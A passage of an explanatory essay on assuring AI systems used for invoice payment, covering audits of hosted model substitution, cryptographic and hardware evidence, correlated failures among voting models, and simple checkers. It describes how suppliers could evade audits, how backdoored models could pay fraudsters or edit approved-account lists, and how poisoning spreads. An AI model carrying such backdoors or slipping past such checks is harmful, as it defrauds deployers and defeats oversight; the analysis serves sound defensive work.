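All these calculations assume that the supplier treats the auditor's requests like anyone else's. A dishonest supplier could try to recognize the audit's requests and send only those to the genuine model. Sixty requests for a random digit from one customer are easy to spot, and so is any published list of questions. Miao and colleagues point out that the share of requests diverted to a substitute may therefore differ between the audit and ordinary traffic. A supplier can also train the substitute to pass the audit. In their paper on IRIS, Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment, GhostPrint, in which a weaker model learned to imitate the signs that audits look for.

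KBF makes an audit harder for the provider to detect because the auditor can generate new, ordinary-looking questions each time and keep them private. API-TAIL uses real conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems. The invoice company can even use its own invoices. It should send the test requests from its normal account, at irregular times, mixed with real work, because an occasional audit from a consultant's new account is much easier to spot.

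Even a well-disguised audit applies only to the time when it was done. A supplier might divert requests to another model only when its computers are busy, so testing at night would miss it, or it might divert only the requests it considers easy. Randomly sampling the company's real traffic handles both cases, provided that the supplier can't distinguish the sample from the rest.

### Evidence that needs the supplier's help

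A cooperative supplier can offer better evidence than statistics on its answers. One modest option is a watermark that an independent auditor controls. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the auditor provides an adapter that makes the model favour a secret set of words in the short summaries of its reasoning. The auditor then counts those words. The count shows which model wrote the summary, but another model may have written the answer.

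With stronger options, the supplier first commits to specific weights by publishing a hash of them, without revealing the weights. Later, the supplier provides evidence that those weights produced a particular answer.

**Zero-knowledge proofs.** The supplier translates the model's calculation into a very long series of whole-number additions and multiplications, then produces a short proof that it carried out every step with the committed weights. The customer can check the proof quickly without learning anything about the weights. A supplier that used other weights has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.

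Proving which model produced an answer is slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation that takes a graphics processor about a second. The proof was small, under 200 kilobytes, but at that speed a supplier could prove only the occasional answer that a customer disputes, not every answer it bills for. A proof system that is secure in theory may also be insecure when implemented in software. In 2025 the cryptographers Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements in one standard type of proof system, if the attacker can design the program that the proof is about.

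**Recomputation.** Having someone else who holds the weights repeat a sample of the work takes much less computation. The supplier stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations with each answer. TOPLOC, a method that the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into its own copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of producing them one by one.

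If the checker recognises every diverted request, *q* in the formula above rises to 1, and about 30 random checks are enough to catch a 10% diversion with 95% probability. But machines running the advertised model can round differently, as they do when they quantise a file, so the checker has to accept small deviations, and a slightly altered model may fit within them. A supplier could also write the answer with a cheaper model, then run the advertised model over that answer once to get the right fingerprint. To catch this, the checker must also test whether the advertised model would plausibly have chosen those words. For a closed model, the developer has to trust the checker with the weights.

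**Secure hardware.** The protected processors that can document a training run can also attest which model answers a request. The processor signs a hash of the program and the model as they load, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer compares this hash with the published one before sending any data. In a 2024 benchmark of NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor, the protection slowed typical requests to a language model by less than 7%. This is the only one of the three options that a busy service could already use for every request.

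Attestation depends on nobody extracting the signing key. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device built from parts costing under $1,000 and placed between a server's processor and its memory. They obtained signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and could then forge attestations, including ones for NVIDIA's graphics processors. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against people with physical access to the machine. Secure hardware therefore works well against a remote intruder or a careless employee, but less well against the host, which owns the building and is the party the customer wants to check. An attestation is more convincing when a small reseller rents its machines from a large cloud company than when it owns the server, because it can't touch the rented hardware.

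As with signatures and attested training, none of this evidence shows that the model is free of defects, because a committed model with a backdoor would pass all three checks.

### Pinning a version and testing it every day

Very few suppliers offer such evidence, so most deployers have to rely on simpler measures. Many suppliers sell a model under both a general name, which always points to the newest version, and a dated name, which always points to the same version. The company should request the dated name. It should also set the temperature, the amount of reasoning and the maximum length itself rather than accept the defaults, because the first of the changes to Claude Code was only a new default. If the supplier returns a version label with each answer, the company should store it with the payment.

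A customer who pins a hosted model is requesting a fixed version, with no technical guarantee of getting it. The supplier can still change the software around that version, and bugs like those of 2025 can affect it. Fixed versions also expire, typically after six to twelve months according to the security company Pentera, which notes that a customer's fine-tune of the model expires at the same time. Pinning doesn't help when the supplier has to switch the model off, which is a reason to have a second supplier ready.

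The company therefore needs regression tests, in which it repeatedly runs a fixed set of old invoices with known correct payments through the whole assistant. The set has to be larger than most people would guess. Suppose the assistant normally gets 97% of invoices right and a silent change lowers this to 94%, doubling the number of wrong payments. With false alarms limited to 5%, the company would notice the change only about 18% of the time using 50 test invoices. Using 300, it would raise the alarm at 15 or more errors and notice the change about 80% of the time.

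Even with 300 payments in the test set, an unchanged assistant makes 15 or more errors in about 4% of runs. Daily testing would produce roughly one false alarm a month, so the company should run the set again before it reacts. It should also compare the assistant's answer for each payment with the previous day's, since two models can have the same score and make different mistakes.

The set's contents matter as much as its size. Anthropic had tested its changes to Claude Code for weeks, but its staff's own use and its standard tests did not at first reproduce the users' complaints. The bug that deleted old reasoning appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, so a test that runs without a break would miss it. The invoice company's tests should copy its clerks' habits, including batches they start before lunch and finish in the afternoon.

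## Do different models fail independently?

A company that keeps a second supplier ready could also use both all the time. If several models from different developers read every invoice, a wrong payment would go through only when enough of them failed on the same invoice. Engineers call these shared failures common-mode failures, and the value of a second or third model depends on how often they happen.

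### Three programs and a vote

N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, uses the same idea. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the programs on the same input and uses the majority's answer.

Suppose each of three programs fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent. Exactly two can fail in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three fail with probability p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

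3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If three models each get 3% of invoices wrong, a majority vote among them would get only 0.26% wrong. This calculation slightly overstates the error rate, because two models that give different wrong answers don't form a majority. It also assumes the models fail independently, which people long took for granted.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-three programs, including six that never failed, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs,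 and eight failed on two of those. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed on only about 126 inputs.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not on a computer, because computers round numbers. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

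Bishop suggests in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that this task may be close to a worst case. The specification combines many conditions with "or", so a wrong "no" on one condition stays hidden whenever another condition is true. Errors in different programs therefore tend to show up on the same inputs. In other experiments, the benefit of voting varied widely. An average trio of programs failed four times less often than a single program in one NASA study, and 13 times less often in a later study with better programs.

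### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independence is unlikely. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible versions that fail on input *x*. If a company picks two versions at random, both fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

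Independence requires the variance to be zero, which means that every input is equally hard.

Invoices clearly aren't. Suppose models fail on 1% of clean invoices and on 21% of bad scans, and one invoice in ten is a bad scan. The average failure rate is 3%, as before. Two models both fail on

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.21² = 0.45%

of invoices, five times the 0.09% that independence predicts. A vote among three fails on about 1.2%, not 0.26%. The correlation between the two models' failures is only 0.12, so a number that looks harmless can cancel much of the benefit.

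Adding versions helps less than it would if versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, reaching a failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas the formula for independent failures predicts five. If more than half of all versions fail on some input, adding versions to the vote makes a wrong answer on that input more likely.

Bishop describes how Littlewood and Miller later refined this argument by pointing out that teams using different methods may find different inputs hard, so their failures could coincide less often than they would by chance. Bishop found an example in his own study of reactor-protection programs. Two programs had faults in similar functions, but the functions were never wrong together because one fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other only a 1 into a 0.

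### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, each of which wrote the program once. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and they ran these on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using different programming languages gave little protection. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

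The researchers then simulated a vote for each of the 17,296 possible trios.

| | Single programs | Votes among three |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

With *p* = 0.000387, the formula for independent failures gives about 0.45 failures per million. The measured average is almost 300 times higher. (The programs differed greatly in quality, but a calculation from their individual failure rates gives an even lower prediction, about 0.3.)

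Ron and colleagues still conclude that voting is useful, since it cut the average number of failures by two-thirds. That figure overstates the benefit, because one very bad program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures, while the other 47 averaged 173 each. Much of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. Of the 11,844 trios that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that never failed on their own, so a correct majority was guaranteed.

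The remaining 5,452 trios failed about 416 times each, mainly because of one geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. When two programs in a trio give the same wrong answer because of this mistake, that answer wins the vote.

So voting protected well against picking an unusually bad program, but poorly against errors caused by a shared misunderstanding. A company that buys models from suppliers it doesn't know has reason to want protection against unusually bad ones.

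### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A month later, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) examined which kind of variety matters. Twelve models attempted 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers measured how much reliability improved when three programs voted, and divided this by the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

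| What varied | All three the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, while asking one model to be creative made almost no difference. Even varied sets of three programs gained less than half of what they would have gained if they failed independently. Average reliability rose from 88% to 90% with three programs and to 91% with five.

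The strongest pair of models reached 97% in these votes, but the better of the two reached 98% alone. A company should therefore find the best single model before it pays for several. The study left out the largest commercial models, and its problems came from programming contests, which have clear specifications. Nogueira and colleagues expect more shared failures in real software, where specifications are vaguer.

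### How often models give the same wrong answer

A vote among models can still produce the right answer when two of them are wrong, if their wrong answers differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong models choose the same answer. The 71 models in the study answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

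Models from the same company agreed more, but models from different companies could also agree closely. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. If the weights are available, testing the models for shared ancestry can sometimes explain such a match.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models had more distinctive failures. Kim's study compared the answers models chose, while Nogueira's compared which tests their programs failed. A company can't assume that more capable models will fail more or less independently on its own task.

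Two studies found that different models tend to make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but voting could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

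The correction for similar test invoices also applies to voters. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), *N* voters with correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and however many models are added, the number stays below 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

Choosing models that write differently can reduce shared mistakes somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how similarly two models write by compressing their answers together and separately. The more space joint compression saves, the more similar the models are. On a scale where 0 means no more shared wrong answers than chance, the most similar pairs among 38 models scored 0.167 and the most different pairs scored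 0.086, so even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce. The method needs only the models' text, so a customer of hosted models could use it to make a shortlist.

### When a second model masks a backdoor

Backdoors can be easier to outvote than ordinary mistakes. Models share mistakes because the same inputs are hard for all of them, but a backdoor's trigger is arbitrary, and a model that nobody has poisoned treats it as ordinary text. Suppose one of three models pays a fraudster whenever an invoice contains a certain reference number. The other two read the supplier's account from the page, so the company outvotes the poisoned model and pays the supplier. The company doesn't need to know the trigger or see any weights. Voting works even against a cryptographic backdoor that no test can find, because the other models don't contain it.

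Experiments in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) support this. Groups of three models mostly or wholly suppressed trigger responses that had been trained into the individual models as ownership marks.

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to check each token that a suspect model generates. It divides the probability the suspect model gives the token by the probability the reference model gives it. If the result is 20 or more, the reference model picks the token instead. This cut the success rates of five backdoor attacks from between 20% and 77% to at most 3%, and generating an answer took about 1.3 times as long. The reference model can be weaker than the suspect model, and can have a backdoor too, as long as a different attacker planted it. But it must split text into the same tokens, which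 in practice often means using a model from the same family.

That requirement is a problem because a vote fails when most of the voters have the same backdoor, and related models are the most likely to share one. Three fine-tunes from three publishers can all descend from one backdoored base model. Models with different ancestors can still learn from the same poisoned web pages, since an attacker who publishes 250 documents can reach every developer who collects them. A volunteer who quantises three clean models, or a dishonest host that runs them, can also compromise all three.

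Developers also train models on other models' answers, which easily spreads ordinary mistakes. A backdoor spreads less readily because it affects the first model's answers only when a prompt contains the trigger. The exception is when both models have the same starting weights, since the owl experiment showed that traits can then pass through unrelated text.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls different supplier names weak evidence that models fail independently. It adds that no group of models can correct a faulty specification. If a company's instructions say to pay whatever account appears on an invoice, three honest models will all agree to pay a fraudster who sends a convincing fake.

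### Stopping when two models disagree

A company that has a clerk to break ties can use two models instead of three and stop whenever they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe this arrangement in the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if a difference between them persisted. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red.

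A wrong payment now happens only if both models fail in the same way. If their failures are independent, this happens on at most p² of invoices, about a third of the rate for a vote among three. But the clerk is interrupted more often. If each model gets 3% wrong, exactly one of them fails on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%, of invoices, so the clerk would have to look at about 580 out of 10,000.

Stopping when the models disagree also helps against an attacker who has backdoored one of them, because the trigger then delays the payment and leaves a record. That record gives the company an actual example of the trigger, which defenders rarely have. But someone has to investigate it, and clerks who see hundreds of harmless disagreements a month may simply approve this one too.

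### What a program can compare, and what it costs

Voting requires a way to decide whether two answers are the same. A program can compare the digits of two bank account numbers, or run different versions of generated code on the same inputs and compare the results. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore finds voting useful mainly for classification, where a model picks from a fixed list.

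Voting among models works better when their wrong answers differ. If 40% of models give the right total and the other 60% give many different totals, the right one still gets the most votes. In a vote between "approve" and "reject", every wrong model gives the same answer, so a right answer with 40% of the vote would lose. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how much of the vote can go to a single wrong answer, rather than counting suppliers.

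Open-ended text is much harder to compare. Two good replies to a supplier's complaint may not share a single sentence, and an attacker can word the same harmful advice in many ways. The company would need another model to judge whether the replies agree, and that model makes mistakes too. Kim and colleagues found that when models judged less accurate models, they rated them too highly because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A company can reduce the problem by asking for the important parts, such as the amount and due date, in separate fields and comparing only those.

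Cost used to limit N-version programming to safety-critical systems, because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written programs have revived interest in it. A company that has several models write code pays for them once, then runs the finished programs for almost nothing. If it uses several models in an invoice assistant, it pays for every model on every invoice, waits for the slowest, and shows its invoices to more model suppliers.

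The same money might achieve more if one model spent longer on each invoice. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares voting with longer reasoning in a simplified model. With probability ρ, all the voters succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent. If each voter fails at rate ε, adding voters cannot push the failure rate below ρ × ε. For a bookkeeping task with a failure rate ε of 5.5% and a correlation ρ of 0.12, this floor is 0.7%. Under other patterns of failure with the same correlation, the floor could be as high as 3.1%. In another example, with a large budget, voting beats longer reasoning only if the correlation is below about 0.5.

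The company can measure how correlated its models' failures are by running the models on old invoices with known correct payments. If two models each get 3% wrong and fail independently, both should fail on about nine of 10,000 invoices. The bad scans described earlier would raise that to about 45, a difference too large to miss. Such a test can't confirm that very reliable models fail independently. Butler and Finelli made this argument for software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two models each fail once in 1,000 invoices, independent failures would coincide about once in a million, which is too rare for the company to check. The test also misses shared backdoors, and the company has to repeat it whenever a supplier updates a model.

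## Can a checker make an unverified model safe to use?

Several models can misread the same invoice, and a company can't test whether very reliable ones fail independently. It can partly avoid this problem by adding a checker, a much simpler component that tests each payment the model proposes before any money moves. For example, a few lines of code can check that the bank account matches the supplier's entry in a list of approved accounts. An engineer can read and understand all of that code, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

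### How much credit the model gets

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two positions on what can justify confidence in a system built on an unverified model. Under the dependability perspective, which they favour, confidence rests only on parts simple enough to understand fully, so the system has to stay safe whatever the model produces. Under the trustworthiness perspective, careful training, analysis and testing can justify some confidence in the model, so part of the case for safety rests on it.

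The dependability perspective suits deployers because they know so little about their models. If the system is safe whatever the model outputs, it doesn't matter whether someone poisoned the training data or the host switched models. A good record may also be weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults that each appear once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 that each appear once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers have seen all its faults and can fix them, but the second system's developers have seen only 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby, who take this example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, expect AI models to resemble the second system.

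The first argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that a checker alone doesn't make a system useful. A checker enforces only the rules that somebody wrote down, and no list of rules covers everything that makes a good driver or bookkeeper. Its interventions can also be crude. An emergency brake prevents some collisions, but a car that needed it at every junction would be unusable. Somebody therefore has to train and test the model until the checker rarely needs to act. Many applications also have modest dependability targets, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing might be enough for those.

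This position lacks strong evidence about large models. Engineers can prove properties of small neural networks, but *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says they cannot do so for the large ones that people want to use. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026), a report on a research meeting about robots, drones and self-driving cars, still lists verification at that scale as an open problem.

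The two positions are extremes, and a company can combine them. It can use the model's test results to estimate how often the checker will have to intervene, while relying on the checker alone to prevent the worst outcomes.

### What happens when the check fails

A checker needs something safe to do when it rejects an action. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex for this purpose. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, well-understood controller stands by as the fallback. Before each action, the checker works out whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards. If it could not, the fallback takes over immediately.

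Suppose a drone has to stay inside a block of airspace, flies at 20 metres per second and needs 50 metres to turn around. If the checker runs twice a second, the drone can travel 10 metres between checks, so the fallback has to take over at least 60 metres from the boundary. Aviation engineers call this pairing of a checker with a fallback run-time assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses it. In their version of the drone example, a conventional navigation system checks the position and a conventional guidance system takes over, so the drone stays inside the boundary even if the AI is malicious.

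The invoice assistant can easily fall back on holding the payment for a clerk. A late payment costs little, but a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover, so the check has to happen before the money is sent. The clerk is an imperfect fallback, though. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend to ignore it or trust it completely. The clerk should therefore see the original invoice and the rule the payment broke, rather than the model's explanation of why the payment is fine.

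### Multiplying the two probabilities

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) works out how much a simple second component improves reliability. The work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it is free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so such a claim is at least conceivable.

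Call a checker perfect if it never misses a dangerous failure, however long it runs. Let *a* be the probability that the main component fails on a given input, and *b* the probability that the checker is imperfect. Then

P(system fails) = P(main component fails and checker misses it)

≤ P(main component fails and checker is imperfect) = a × b.

The inequality holds because a perfect checker misses nothing. If the model fails on one input in 1,000 and the checker has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one input in a million.

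Multiplying the model's failure rate by *b* works because *b* is the probability that the checker has a flaw, not the rate at which it fails. Whether the checker has a flaw doesn't depend on which invoice arrives next, so learning that it has one doesn't change the probability that the model will misread this invoice. Multiplying the failure rates of two models was a mistake because the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby also assume that an imperfect checker fails whenever the main component does, which makes the result pessimistic.

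They then add a term *C* for causes that defeat both parts at once, such as a misunderstood requirement:

P(system fails) ≤ C + a × b, approximately.

For a system like a reactor shutdown, they suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*. With the numbers above, the total is 0.00001 + 0.000001, or about one in 91,000. The common causes now contribute ten times as much to the total as the product does, so a better model or a better checker would hardly lower it.

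An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005 is an example of such a cause. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty. The computer controlling the fuel could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and it still counted one of them as working. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

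False alarms can be dangerous too. In 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor followed its rule correctly. A checker can therefore be perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense and still do harm if its rule is wrong.

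### What a backdoor does to the calculation

The model's failure rate of one in 1,000 is an average over ordinary invoices. On an invoice that contains the trigger, a reliable backdoor makes the model fail every time. The first factor becomes 1, and the bound rises from one in a million to

1 × 0.001 = 0.001,

plus the common causes. All the testing that went into the model's low error rate contributes nothing here, and only the checker stands between the attacker and the money.

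This doesn't mean that one fraudulent invoice in 1,000 gets through. If the checker is perfect, it stops every payment that breaks its rule, even if the attacker sends a million invoices. If it has a flaw the attacker knows about, all of his payments may get through. Littlewood and Rushby's assumption that an imperfect checker always fails when it matters may be too pessimistic for accidents, but it is realistic when an attacker is looking for the flaw.

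For the same reason, a checker that catches 99.9% of ordinary errors is much weaker against an attacker than one with a 99.9% chance of being perfect. The attacker can aim for the 0.1% of errors that the first one misses. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the calculation to a "quasi-perfect" component, one whose chance of failure is extremely small. This is useful against accidents, but an attacker may find it easy to trigger a flaw that ordinary inputs almost never reach.

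Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *b* between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for software that experts have analysed thoroughly. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers have to replace the component. A value this low is plausible for a short program that compares two account numbers, but probably not for a checker with thousands of rules and exceptions.

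The attacker may also bypass the checker. If the assistant can edit the list of approved accounts, a backdoored model can add the fraudster's account and then pay it. The company therefore has to restrict the model's access so that it can't change the list.

### Cheap checks

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A program that can't read an invoice can still reject many wrong payments, even without information about how the model arrived at them.

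| Output | Check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Any field | Type: the date is a date, the amount a positive number | A wrong value of the right type |
| Invoice total | Arithmetic: the lines add up to the total | Wrong lines that add up |
| Bank account | Comparison with the approved list | A fraudulent account already on the list |
| Program code | Tests | Behaviour that no test sets off |
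| Mathematical proof | A proof checker | A proof of the wrong statement |
| Movement of a machine | Limits on speed and position | Harmful movements within the limits |

Some of these checks catch accidents but not attacks. An international bank account number, or IBAN, contains two check digits. To test it, a program moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and checks that dividing the result by 97 leaves a remainder of 1. This catches every mistake in a single digit, and a random wrong number passes only about once in 97 times. But a fraudster's own account has a valid IBAN, so it passes this test, and the comparison with the approved list has to catch it.

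Tests of program code have the same weakness. A model with a hidden trigger can write code that passes every test but misbehaves on one input the testers did not think of. A proof can rule this out because it covers all inputs.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and another program, the proof checker, confirms every step. The checker is small, and people have verified it separately. Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Language models now write them quickly, and it doesn't matter whether the model is reliable or even honest. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

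The clearest example comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of proof in 11 days. That is too much for anyone to read, but a reader only has to trust the proof checker and confirm that the one-line final statement correctly states Fermat's theorem, using the usual definitions.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this approach to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Passing a fuzz test doesn't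 prove that a library never crashes.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each of 239 fuzz-test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. If an attacker had hidden a crash behind a secret trigger, the proof would have failed even if nobody else knew the trigger.

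Someone who uses one of these libraries still has to trust several things:

- **The property.** A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing satisfies the theorem. Claude also fixed bugs along the way, and a malicious fix that never caused a crash would not have violated the theorem either.
- **The test programs.** The theorem covers only the parts of a library that these programs use, in the way they use them.
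- **The model of the computer.** The proofs describe a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers and laptops have other processors, and the compiled code for those is different.
- **The proof checker,** and whoever ran it on the published files.

None of these requires trust in Claude. Even if a backdoored model had written all 180 million lines, a proof that passed the checker would be just as valid. But if the model also chooses which property to prove, someone should supervise that choice, because the model could otherwise prove something true but useless.

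A company could use such proofs for the checker in its invoice assistant. A model could write both the code that compares accounts and a proof that payments go only to accounts on the list. An engineer would then need to read only the one-sentence rule.

### When nobody can write the rule

Nobody can state as a theorem that a reply to an angry supplier is polite, accurate and wise. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest checking for specific hazards instead, which is often possible without defining a good answer. If a bank worries that a model discriminates, it can submit the same loan application twice with only the applicant's race or sex changed, and hold the application if the decisions differ. This check detects one kind of bias but doesn't test whether the decision was sensible.

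A model can also give a reason that a program can check, such as that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. If the bank's policy contains no such threshold, the program rejects the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that such explanations can be manipulated. The check is safer if the program applies the policy itself, because then it doesn't matter whether the explanation describes what happened inside the model.

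Engineers can test an AI model's aeroplane design in a simulator, but the simulator may not be able to handle an asymmetric design. The safe response is to reject any design the tool can't analyse, which means losing some good and original ones.

### When the checker has to see

The checker has to read a scanned invoice to confirm that the payment amount matches it. The only programs that read scans well are trained on data, so nobody can fully understand them either. If the checker instead relies on the text the assistant extracted, it will approve any amount the assistant misread.

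Self-driving cars have the same problem in a more dangerous form. An ordinary program can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit any of the objects the car has detected, but it can't protect a pedestrian whom the car has not detected or has misclassified. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

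Engineers can design the checker to need less detail about its surroundings than the AI model does. Radar can detect that something is ahead without identifying it, which is enough for an emergency brake. Such a brake is easier to verify, but it covers only some dangers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, current emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against cars coming from the side at intersections.

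Another option is to add a layer between the main system and the last-resort safety system. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a second system that intervenes when conditions approach a limit, and a simple shutdown system as the last resort. A self-driving car could use a second, cautious AI that changes lanes early to avoid an unidentified object, so that the emergency brake rarely has to act. Nobody can give strong guarantees for the middle layer, but it doesn't need them because safety depends on the last layer.

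Sometimes the best solution is to change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an automatic shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. The invoice company could ask its suppliers to send invoices as structured data, with the amount in a labelled field. An ordinary program could then read the amount, and the company would need the model only for suppliers who still send scans.

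### When the checker is another language model

Many tasks have no simple rule for checking a model's output, so developers often ask a second language model to judge it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies on the security of AI-assisted programming and found that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement.

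Adding such a checker does not improve the bound given by the two-channel formula. A language model certainly makes some mistakes, so *b* is 1 and the bound is the first model's failure rate. The checker may still help a great deal in practice, but the company has to measure how much. If the assistant gets 3% of invoices wrong and the second model misses a tenth of those errors, 0.3% of payments will be wrong. The company has to measure the second model's miss rate on the assistant's actual errors, because models tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves, as Kim and colleagues found.

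Measured error rates are far higher than one in 1,000. In one study that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, a language model extracted data from materials science papers and repeatedly criticised and corrected its own work. Its precision was around 90%, so about one in ten of its entries was still wrong. Newer models probably do better, but a model reviewing its own work is the least independent checker available.

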